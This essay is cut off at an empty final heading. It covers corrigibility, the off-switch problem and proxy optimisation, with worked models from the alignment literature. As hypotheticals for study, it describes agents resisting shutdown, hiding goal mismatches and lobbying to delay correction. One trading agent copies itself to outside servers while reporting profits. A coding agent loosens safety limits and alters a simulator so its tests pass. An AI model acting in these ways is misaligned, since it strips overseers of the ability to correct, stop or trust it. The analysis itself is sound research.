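# Corrigibility and the off-switch problem for agents that optimise proxies

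## Proxies, true utility and the two problems of an off switch

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and to leave intact their power to correct it. This disposition is worth having because of the off-switch problem, which is the practical difficulty of having a working way to halt an AI system that does harm and using it at the right time. The term "off switch" covers any means of halting the system, such as a button, a typed command or the withdrawal of its access to computers and networks.

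*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machine lets people turn it off and people can tell when to do so. To tell, they need to know how the machine is affecting the things they care about.

### What people want and what the agent pursues

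An education ministry might want a school to turn out pupils who read well, think clearly and stay curious. It cannot sit in every classroom, so it sets the school a target that it can check, the average test score. Economists call the school the agent and the ministry, on whose behalf the school acts, the principal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that in economists' models, a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions it observes only imperfectly. Choosing an objective for an AI system is a closely related task, in which the agent is the system and the principal is the user, designer or company it serves.

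A utility function gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. True utility is the function that ranks states by how good they are according to the values of the person or people the system serves. A proxy is a simpler or measurable objective that the agent receives instead. Suppose an education ministry's true utility for a school is the sum of two marks out of 100, one for test results and one for curiosity, and the proxy is the test mark alone. If a school's marks change from 60 and 50 to 75 and 30, true utility falls from 110 to 105, while the proxy rises by 15. Curiosity is here an unmentioned attribute, meaning something people care about that the proxy does not refer to.

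A "true" utility function does not require one correct number for each state. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that multiplying the function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, makes no difference to the model. The function can include fairness and justice as well as happiness. Neth does assume that there is a correct way to trade one good against another, including one person's welfare against another's, and he sets aside how anyone would find it. Assuming a correct trade-off is a large step for a school, since parents, pupils and ministers may well disagree about what schooling is for.

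Designers use proxies because they can seldom write down true utility in full, as people care about too many attributes to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare the objective of an AI system to a commercial contract, which leaves out contingencies because drafting takes thought and money, people make mistakes, and courts cannot enforce every term. Their example is a service that ranks videos and posts. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but measuring the quality of engagement or the diversity of content takes real effort, and they can hardly measure the community's well-being at all.

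Vagueness is a further obstacle. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, observes that no simple formula determines what people prefer in each situation. Neth suggests that someone who is sure two things matter, but has no idea how much weight to give each, might just add them up and use the sum as a proxy. That proxy includes everything that matters but can still rank states wrongly. Another kind of proxy tracks only something correlated with what people value for its own sake, as when a ministry counts attendance because pupils who attend tend to learn. Neth concentrates on proxies that leave attributes out, as test scores do, because the limits of measurement produce them so readily.

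Pursuing a proxy can do good for a while. Neth describes a university department that uses the number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first the research improves. But because time is limited, its members start to flood journals with variations of the same paper, and the research gets worse while the count keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility arbitrarily low. Even without this result, the department's example is reason enough to want a way to stop the pursuit of a proxy.

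### An agent that accepts correction

If designers expect the objective to be wrong somewhere, they will want to be able to stop the agent and repair it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion with four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
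3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

Obeying the button would not be enough. An agent could stop at every press and still give its programmers false reports so that they never saw a reason to press it. It could answer every question honestly but keep working after the wire to the button came loose. Or it could hand its work to a copy of itself that has no button.

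There is less agreement on how much active help to ask of the agent. GreaterWrong's *Corrigibility*, a wiki entry from a forum on AI alignment, separates a weaker form, in which the agent only refrains from interfering, from a stronger one, in which it would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button. The entry leaves the stronger form out of its primary definition because people might prefer an agent to stay passive about its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues go further than that definition by including repair. Thornley uses a narrower term, "shutdownable", for an agent that shuts down when people want it to, and leaves repair and modification aside.

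Corrigibility is appealing partly because it seems to spare designers from having to state true utility in full, which they cannot do. Nayebi (2026) presents it as an alternative to specifying all of human value. Designers instead aim for a system that stays open to correction if it goes astray, though somebody still has to notice when it does.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

On the standard argument, an agent can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no instinct of self-preservation. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee does not arrive, so a robot that picks its actions by how well they serve the goal has some reason to keep the switch from working. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, put it in a line often repeated in the field, "you can't fetch the coffee if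 you're dead". Soares and colleagues extend the point to almost any utility function, because an agent that maximises it can reach higher values if it continues to operate.

Attempts to change an agent's goal meet the same obstacle. In GreaterWrong's example, the makers of a stamp-collecting agent propose to alter it to prefer bottle caps. The change would lead to fewer stamps, which is a loss by the agent's present preferences. Learning that its makers had always meant it to collect bottle caps would not help, because the agent would still evaluate the change by its existing utility function. It may even have a reason to hide the mismatch between its goal and the one they intended.

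This argument applies only if the agent pursues a goal that shutdown would frustrate, takes account of people's ability to shut it down, and has some means of interfering. People dispute these conditions. Thornley notes that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, lacks at least the last two, and whether it stops depends only on what people want. Some commentators have held that no machine would resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes for the sake of discussion that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximising expected utility, but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. He also refers readers to J. Dmitri Gallow's critical discussion of the whole argument. The coffee robot example shows designers a possibility to guard against,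 but it is not enough to predict what any particular system will do.

### Knowing when to stop

The incentive problem is how to build an agent that has no reason to resist or manipulate shutdown. Soares and colleagues set this high standard because they think it unwise to build a system that has reason to resist its creators but is unable to. An agent smarter than its creators might get around restraints that they thought were solid. *The Off-Switch Game* models this problem as a robot's choice between acting, switching itself off and letting a human decide.

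An agent with no such reason would still leave its overseers with the information problem, which is knowing in time that stopping is better than going on. Both problems appear in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model once the human can intervene. At regular intervals, the human looks at everything that has happened to the world so far, then sends the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or sends the signal OFF. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask how much utility the robot can deliver "before it needs to be turned off". They state separately that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy. The human in their model can see the whole state of the world and judge it by true utility, but a ministry with a table of test scores is far from able to do either.

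The two problems can occur together or apart:

| | The overseer can tell when to stop | The overseer cannot tell when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent accepts shutdown** | A warehouse robot stacks crates across a fire exit. The supervisor sees it and halts it. | A tutoring system drills pupils for the test at the expense of everything else. It would stop on command, but the scores look excellent and nobody gives the command. |
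| **The agent resists shutdown** | Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice sees the water rising and cannot make the enchanted brooms stop fetching more. | A trading program copies itself to outside servers while its reports show steady profits. Nobody knows that there is anything to stop. |

The tutoring system can satisfy all four of Soares and colleagues' requirements and still leave true utility lower than when it started. Suppose that its proxy is the average test score, which rises by five points every term. In the first term pupils learn to read better, and true utility goes up by 3. In the second it goes up by 1. After that, the score rises only because the system drills pupils on question formats, which takes time they once spent on stories and experiments, and true utility changes by −1, −3 and −5 in the third, fourth and fifth terms. The running total is therefore 3, 4, 3, 0 and −5. The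 turning point, when true utility stops rising and begins to fall, comes at the end of the second term. A ministry that stops the system then keeps a gain of 4, while one that finds out only at the end of the fifth term is left with a loss of 5. The system is equally obedient in both cases, so the difference of 9 is due entirely to when the ministry gives the order. These figures are invented, but true utility follows the same pattern whenever the proxy keeps rising past the turning point.

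Three bad terms are more or less recoverable, but other mistakes may not be. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) designs a safety layer meant to make agents corrigible, but warns that even with this layer, discovering a loophole in the agent's objective "might not always be a survivable event". A corrigible agent will not resist repair once people have found the fault, but the harm may come before they find it. Holtman concludes that designers should still work to write the safest objective they can.

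*Human Control* (2023) builds this concern into its definition of success. An agent solves a shutdown problem if it obtains non-negative expected human utility, where zero is a neutral outcome. By that standard, the tutoring system fails if its overseers can be expected to notice the problem only after five terms, even if it then shuts down promptly. A ministry could also act too early. If it panicked and shut the system down at the end of the first term, it would give up a unit of true utility, and if it never switched the system on, it would run no risk but gain nothing.

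An agent can also make the information problem worse. Holtman simulates one that runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car. The people around it like petrol cars at first, gradually discover their disadvantages, and after six time steps press a button that changes the reward for each new petrol car to −2. Once they have pressed it, the agent complies and makes electric cars. But in any step it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. It loses 2 units of reward by doing this, but each step of delay lets it make ten petrol cars, worth 20, instead of ten electric ones, worth 10, so it lobbies. In the runs where a single act of lobbying delayed the press by a step and a half or more, the people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life.

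Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation is aimed at this kind of conduct, and an agent that followed it would remove one source of its overseers' ignorance. But the ministry would still be ignorant of the pupils' curiosity, because the tutoring system doesn't measure curiosity and so has nothing about it to conceal.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the same question on a larger scale, for an off switch under national or international control. It asks who should hold the switch and how to secure it against hackers and AI systems. It also lists "When should an Off Switch be pressed?" as an open question and calls for work on what might count as a point of no return. The ministry would find the timing hard to judge because its figures are the proxy itself, so they look best when the system is pursuing the proxy hardest. To find the turning point, it would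 have to learn about the pupils from another source, such as classroom visits or conversations with their parents.

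## When optimising a proxy starts to do harm

True utility need not rise and then fall, as it did for the tutoring system. Optimising an incomplete proxy might do good indefinitely, or do harm from the start. The outcome depends on what the agent has to give up to raise the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built their model to work out which outcome to expect.

### A world with a limited budget

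In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. True utility, U, increases whenever one attribute increases and the rest stay the same. A second function, C, measures the resources a state uses and also increases with each attribute. A state s is feasible only if it fits within the available budget, meaning C(s) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous.

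The robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and increases with each of those J. It then changes the state gradually, within the budget, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The model puts no other limit on the robot's path, so the results hold for any method of optimisation.

Neth gives a simple example in which only two attributes matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is their sum, x + y. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each further unit of either attribute therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

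Suppose that the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. Suppose also that the robot is efficient, in the sense that it lowers beauty only to pay for more happiness. Its path then looks like this:

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.585 | 3 | 20 | 6.585 |
| Robot trades beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
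| Trade continues | 4.170 | 1 | 20 | 5.170 |
| No beauty left to trade | 4.248 | 0 | 20 | 4.248 |

In the first step, the robot uses the 4 spare units to increase happiness without reducing beauty. This raises true utility to 6.585, close to the 6.644 of the best feasible state, where x and y are both about 3.32. After that, the robot can increase happiness only by reducing beauty.

These trades are bad because happiness has a lower sensitivity than beauty, meaning that it yields less true utility per unit of resource spent on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the rate at which U rises with an attribute, divided by the rate at which C does. When the spare resources run out, sensitivity is about 0.12 for happiness and 0.18 for beauty, so moving a small amount of resource from beauty to happiness loses more true utility than it gains. The robot makes the move anyway because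 the proxy doesn't include the loss. By the time x is 4 and y is 2, the sensitivities are 0.09 and 0.36, and each trade does more damage than the last.

Whether people end up worse off depends on the starting state. From x = 2 and y = 2, with true utility 4, the robot can raise happiness to 4 before it has to reduce beauty, and true utility climbs to 6. True utility then falls to 4.248, as before, which is still slightly above where it started. If the world starts with no spare resources, at x = 3.585 and y = 3, true utility falls from the first step.

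### Why unmentioned attributes end at their floor

Beauty ends at zero in this example, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 implies. The theorem shows that if the state converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum.

If beauty were above its floor at the resting point, the robot could lower it slightly. This would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on beauty, but it would reduce the cost, which rises and falls with every attribute. The robot could then increase an attribute that the proxy does include. Because cost is continuous, some small enough increase would fit within the budget, and it would raise the proxy. But at the resting point the proxy is already as high as the robot can make it, so beauty must be at its floor. The same reasoning applies to every other attribute the proxy leaves out.

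The proof uses only the proxy and the cost. It doesn't depend on how much people value the attributes the proxy leaves out, so the robot gives up something precious as readily as something trivial. For the same reason, the theorem does not show that optimisation is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal, since people might be able to do without the attributes that end up at their minimum values.

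Their own illustration is a service that ranks videos and posts, where true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the service optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Optimising a proxy made of other pairs of attributes also ends in a loss of true utility.

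The turning point can come some time after the spare resources run out. Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only the two that start at 2. The robot raises that pair evenly and lowers the other pair evenly. Its early trades help because they take from plentiful attributes and give to scarce ones. The total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when the pair in the proxy are at about 7.07 and the others are at 0.

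However, the example breaks the model's rule that cost rises with every attribute, because squaring makes cost increase as an attribute falls below 0. The robot would therefore leave diversity and well-being at 0 even if they could go lower, and the total would settle at 14.1 however low the floors were. The example illustrates overoptimisation, but not the unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss later.

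### What "arbitrarily costly" means

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly", for some number u, if true utility is bound to end up at u or below as the robot maximises the proxy. (If the proxy never settles and only keeps returning towards its highest value, true utility must keep dropping back to about u or lower.) Theorem 2 states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
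- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

A set of states is compact if it contains its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. The set here contains its boundary because U and C are continuous, so it is compact if going far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or brings U below u. Neth's example meets this condition even without the floors. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32 without breaking the budget, so if their sum must be at least u, neither can fall below u − 4.32.

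The step from compactness to harm uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed budget to raise the proxy further, provided that the floor leaves room. The highest proxy values therefore occur only in states with true utility below u, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in one of them.

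Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. U and C must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. The sensitivity of each attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. An extra unit of any attribute must also raise C by at least some fixed amount. Roughly, these conditions describe goods for which each extra unit adds less to U, or more to C, than the one before.

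Under Theorem 2, the loss can be arbitrarily large only across a family of worlds with lower and lower floors, because B depends on u. In any single world the loss has a limit, because true utility cannot fall below the value it has when every attribute is at its floor. In Neth's example, if beauty could go far below zero, the robot would end with x at about 4.32 and y at its floor. True utility would then end below 0 only if the floor were lower than about −4.32, and below −100 only if the floor were lower than about −104.3. With the floor at 0, as Neth has it, true utility ends no lower than 4.248.

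The theorem also describes only where true utility ends up after unlimited optimisation, not how long that takes, which could be a week or a million years. Neth points out that anything more definite about speed would need further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

### Comparing the end with the start

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. His example satisfies the condition, but optimising the proxy from x = 2 and y = 2 leaves people better off, because beauty reaches its minimum before the damage outweighs the gain.

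His second example makes the weakness clearer. Suppose the x term in the constraint is multiplied by eight, so that 8·2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, while true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Compactness still holds. But raising x now reduces y so much that the best feasible state has x = 0. A robot that maximises y also chooses that state, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

In another way, compactness is too strong, because it rules out any true utility function with a lower limit. Every state is at least as good as that limit, so the set in the definition becomes the whole set of states with C(s) ≤ 0, which stretches downwards without end because the definition leaves out the floors. Yet proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a function that squeezes the same sum into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking of states stays the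 same, so true utility starts to fall at exactly the same point on the robot's path, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor. If it holds, Theorem 1 implies that the robot's resting point is not one of the best states. Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

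Minimal Balance does not determine whether people end up worse off than they started, so Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor at the start and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, Actual Balance implies that true utility eventually drops below its starting level. In the happiness and beauty example, no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.248. Actual Balance therefore holds for a start at x = 3 and y = 3, which is worth 6, and fails for a start at x = 2 and y = 2, which is worth 4.

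Both conditions assume less about true utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states, but no measure of how much better one is than another. People can therefore use both conditions even if they doubt that a single number can express how good a state of the world is.

Where such numbers are available, Neth uses them to measure the damage. The best feasible state in his example has a utility of 6.644 and the robot's final state 4.248, so using the proxy loses about 2.4 compared with the ideal. Finding out and pursuing true utility is worthwhile if doing so would lose less than that. Compared with doing nothing, the proxy lowers utility by about 1.75 when the robot starts at 3 and 3, and raises it by about 0.25 when the robot starts at 2 and 2.

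Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 already shows that the robot reaches a state where the unmentioned attributes are at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the present one. The condition is useful because it shows people exactly what they would have to believe to accept that conclusion. A ministry can probably say whether a school with excellent test scores and no curiosity at all would be worse than the school it has now, even if it could never write down its true utility function.

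### When one good makes another cheaper

Neth keeps the assumption that cost increases with every attribute, and much depends on it. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could miss this.

If increasing any attribute takes more resources, a state that is better in all respects always takes more resources than a worse one. But many real improvements save resources. A school that repairs its broken heating gets warmer classrooms, better test results and lower fuel bills. According to this objection, the finding that proxies cause harm is largely a consequence of assuming that such cases don't occur.

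The model allows every attribute to improve at once while there are spare resources, as when happiness and beauty both rise from 2 to 3. It excludes any unmentioned attribute whose increase leaves more resources for the proxy. The proof of Theorem 1 needs this exclusion because every cut in an unmentioned attribute has to free resources that the robot can use.

A small change to the constraint shows how much difference this makes. Let x stand for test results and y for pupils' rest, neither of which can fall below 0, and let a state be feasible if x + (y − 3)² ≤ 5. Teaching tired pupils takes more resources, and so does providing rest beyond y = 3. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. A robot that starts at x = 1 and y = 1 will end at x = 5 and y = 3. It raises rest even though the proxy does not include it, and true utility rises from 2 to 8, close to the maximum of 8.25.

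Savings of this kind do run out, as defenders of the model can point out. Once people or machines use every resource as well as possible, more of one thing means less of another. Economists call these states the Pareto frontier. But this limit does not restore Theorem 1. In the example with rest, the robot stops at the end of the frontier that is best for test results, where rest is 3, well above its floor. How much people lose by a proxy depends on how bad the end of the frontier that is best for the proxy is, and the model's assumption about cost fixes that in advance.

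Another reply is that every improvement uses some energy, because computation does, but the amount is far too small to cancel the saving from teaching pupils who are awake.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only proxies with unmentioned attributes. A designer might hope to escape the problem by listing everything, but the proxy could still give the attributes the wrong weights. In Neth's example, suppose that the proxy includes both happiness and beauty but multiplies happiness by some weight. The correct weight is 1. The robot then ends up in these states:

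| Weight on happiness | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

If the world starts at a true utility of 6, optimising a proxy with a weight that is wrong by a factor of 2 still achieves most of the possible gain. With an error of a factor of 4, there is no gain, and an error of a factor of 19 is as bad as leaving beauty out altogether.

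Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study such cases in general. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it leaves expected true utility at or below a level η, for every way of optimising and every starting point. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion to the paper, a proxy that rises with every attribute can still bring true utility down to its lowest value on the Pareto frontier if the attributes cannot grow without limit. In the companion's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it serves as many meals as it can and gives up satisfaction completely.

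A proxy can also match true utility in almost every state and still lead to catastrophe because it is wrong about one. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. People rate three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent's ratings are the same except that it gives the collision 1.0, so it causes the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect, a test based on the share of states with matching ratings can rule out catastrophe only by requiring all the ratings to match.

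These results show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely a designer is to end up with one. The companion paper acknowledges that some of the proxies in the proofs are unnatural. It proposes estimating the probabilities next, perhaps by assuming that simpler proxies are more likely. But the estimates could then be almost anything, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

### What a more capable agent can reach

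A further objection is that, even if trade-offs exist, an agent may not be able to make them at will, because each action it chooses affects many attributes together. For example, a simple tutoring program that can only choose which passages pupils read cannot easily raise their test scores without also teaching them to read. The more of people's concerns the proxy covers, the harder it is to raise the proxy while damaging the concerns it leaves out. A roughly correct proxy may therefore be good enough for an agent of limited ability.

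This objection gets weaker as agents become more capable. A more capable tutor might predict the exam questions and drill pupils on nothing else. Designers can tolerate less error in a proxy as the agent gets better at separating what the proxy covers from what it leaves out, so safety depends on whether proxies improve fast enough to keep up. Neth also warns that optimisation can separate attributes that normally occur together. He expects the problem to be worse for AI than for people, because training optimises heavily for the proxy and a system used worldwide can spread the damage much further.

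Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot always ends up maximising its proxy, so their model reveals little about how an agent's ability matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* focuses on ability. It considers objectives that score an agent only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them, and compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. One has random, untrained controls and most likely falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal, and it understands the world well enough to make it unrecognisable. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of the outcomes these two robots produce.

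On this account, the harm comes from the agent's competence. The paper describes a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software and optimises a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulator tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted. A highly capable agent notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

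The paper's main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. The limit, in bits, is D divided by p. Here p is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome on request. If p is one in a million, the designer needs something like a list of a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible in the world as it is. D measures the gap between the safety threshold, a, and the value b that comes from pursuing a random goal (with an allowance for its spread):

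D = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must then contain at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. D also grows very slowly as b shrinks, and making b a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits. The paper reaches a prohibitive total by supposing that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But for D to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare, and the theorem does not prove that they are.

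The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences don't fit this assumption, since anyone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer the same about the next city. A second version of the theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about another. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. It argues convincingly that greater ability can turn a harmless proxy into a dangerous one, but its case for how much information a safe proxy would need is weaker.

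The same paper has a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information about people's preferences a proxy is allowed to contain, an agent that optimises some proxy within that limit to some degree will do better than an agent that knows nothing. The only condition is that the best policies available to the agent that knows nothing sometimes differ in their true value. In Neth's example, an agent that cannot raise happiness above 3.585 leaves the world with a value of 6.585, while an agent with the same proxy that can raise happiness to 4.248 leaves it with a value of 4.248. The law guarantees that a suitable limit on optimisation exists but provides no way to find it. To set the limit at 3.585, a designer would have to know when more happiness starts to reduce beauty, and the proxy contains no information about beauty.

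## What someone must know to stop in time

A designer who limits an agent in advance has to predict where harm will begin. A person who holds an off switch can watch the agent work and wait. She still has to recognise the moment to press it, and the proxy's readings cannot identify that moment for her. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right moment to stop an agent comes when its further work would lower true utility rather than raise it.
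2. The proxy's readings do not settle whether further work would raise or lower true utility.
3. So anyone who stops the agent at the right moment, except by luck, is using information about people's true preferences that the proxy lacks.

"Further work" here means everything the agent would still do, not just its next step. A school that reorganises its timetable may have a bad fortnight before things improve, and its head teacher would be wrong to give up on the first bad day. This complication does not arise in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, because true utility has a single peak and keeps falling after it.

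### One reading, several right answers

Suppose that true utility in that example is x + w·y, where w is the weight that people give to beauty. Everything else stays as before: the proxy is happiness, the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The robot's path is the same for every w, because w appears in neither the proxy nor the budget. But the path is worth different amounts to people with different weights:

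| Weight on beauty (w) | True utility at the start | True utility when the proxy reads 4 | Highest true utility | Proxy reading at that peak | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6.585 | 3.585 | 4.248 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.105 | 3.737 | 4.248 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.248 |
| 0.04 | 3.12 | 4.08 | 4.248 | 4.248 | 4.248 |

When the proxy is 4, beauty is 2 in every row. If w is 1, true utility has risen to 6.585 and fallen back to 6, so the agent has just lost all its gain. If w is 0.25, true utility is at its peak, and if w is 0.04, it is still rising.

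The difference comes from how much beauty the robot gives up for each unit of happiness. At x = 4 and y = 2, a small increase in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much, because 2^4 divided by 2^2 is 4. True utility therefore changes at a rate of 1 − 4w per unit of happiness, which is negative if w is above 0.25 and positive if w is below it. The ratio rises as the robot continues, and reaches 19 just as beauty runs out. If w is below 1/19, even the last trade increases true utility, so stopping never helps.

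Earlier readings do not help either, since they are also the same in every row. Any rule that uses only the readings will stop the robot at the same point whatever people want. The rule "stop at 4" is perfect for w = 0.25, but it loses the whole gain of 0.585 for w = 1 and misses a further gain of about 0.17 for w = 0.04.

An overseer could watch how fast the happiness readings rise and stop the robot when the rise slows, which may happen once the spare resources run out, at x = 3.585. This rule works fairly well. Beauty has not fallen yet, so people are better off than at the start in every row, and the largest loss compared with the peak is about 0.54, for w = 0.04. But the readings alone are not enough to justify the rule. Somebody must already know that people care about something the proxy leaves out, and that the slowdown marks the point where the robot starts to take it from them.

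The overseer might also know that the proxy omits exactly one attribute, that true utility is a weighted sum and that the budget is 20. Without some idea of w, she still could not tell which row of the table she was in, so she would not know when to stop.

She also needs to see what is happening to beauty. Suppose w is 1 but the budget is 24 instead of 20. The robot can now raise happiness to 4 while beauty stays at 3, since 2^4 + 2^3 = 24. True utility then peaks on this path, at 7. With a budget of 20, the whole gain has been lost by the time happiness reads 4, even though people's preferences are identical. To stop in time, the overseer must know both what the agent is giving up and whether people would accept the exchange.

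A timer that halts the robot on a fixed day could stop it at the right time by luck, which the conclusion allows for. If someone sets the timer using her knowledge of how much people value beauty, she has supplied the missing information in advance. The information could also come from a second measure, a survey or people's complaints. The argument does not require a human to supply it, and whether an AI could do so is a separate question.

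### Recognising harm without specifying the goal

The overseer does not need to know the whole true utility function. When the proxy reads 4, she only has to judge whether a little more happiness would be worth the beauty lost. She may be able to do this by looking at what is happening, even if she could never put a number on w, her weight on beauty. Her judgements would roughly reveal w. If she judges that things are still improving at x = 3.9 and getting worse at x = 4, w must be between 0.25 and 0.34.

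Neth's strategy of "chill optimization" relies on judgements of this kind. People make the best proxy they can, let the agent optimise it and stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and begin again. The strategy may never reach the best feasible state, and it may not even improve on the starting state, because true utility can fall from the first step. But people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, and stopping when it falls limits the damage from any one proxy.

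Specifying a goal is harder than recognising harm because the designer has to deal with every case in advance. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the number of possible settings doubles with each switch, so with twenty switches the designer has more than a million to get right. Someone watching the railway has to judge only the settings the agent chooses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar point about reward functions, the numerical objectives designers use in training. Designers can usually patch a reward function to rule out a failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

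Even an overseer with good judgement has to look in the right place, which people often fail to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter the work of AI agents, cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects. Such checks can act as a second proxy. An overseer who runs more of them may become more confident without learning anything about the attributes the checks leave out.

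She also has to learn of the harm soon enough. Neth notes that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed. A school that drills its pupils may produce adults who never read books, but nobody will see this in the term when the drilling starts.

Finally, the overseer has to know what is causing the change. In Neth's model, the agent causes every change in true utility, but he acknowledges that a natural disaster or hostile people could also lower it. Suppose that outside events lower true utility by 3 units a week while the agent raises it by 1. True utility then falls by 2 units a week, and an overseer who stopped the agent for that reason would make it fall by 3. She could also make the opposite mistake. If outside events add 3 units a week and the agent takes away 2, she sees an improvement of 1 and leaves the agent running. So even if she could measure true utility perfectly, she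 would still have to compare it with what it would have been without the agent, which she cannot observe.

### The human who can intervene

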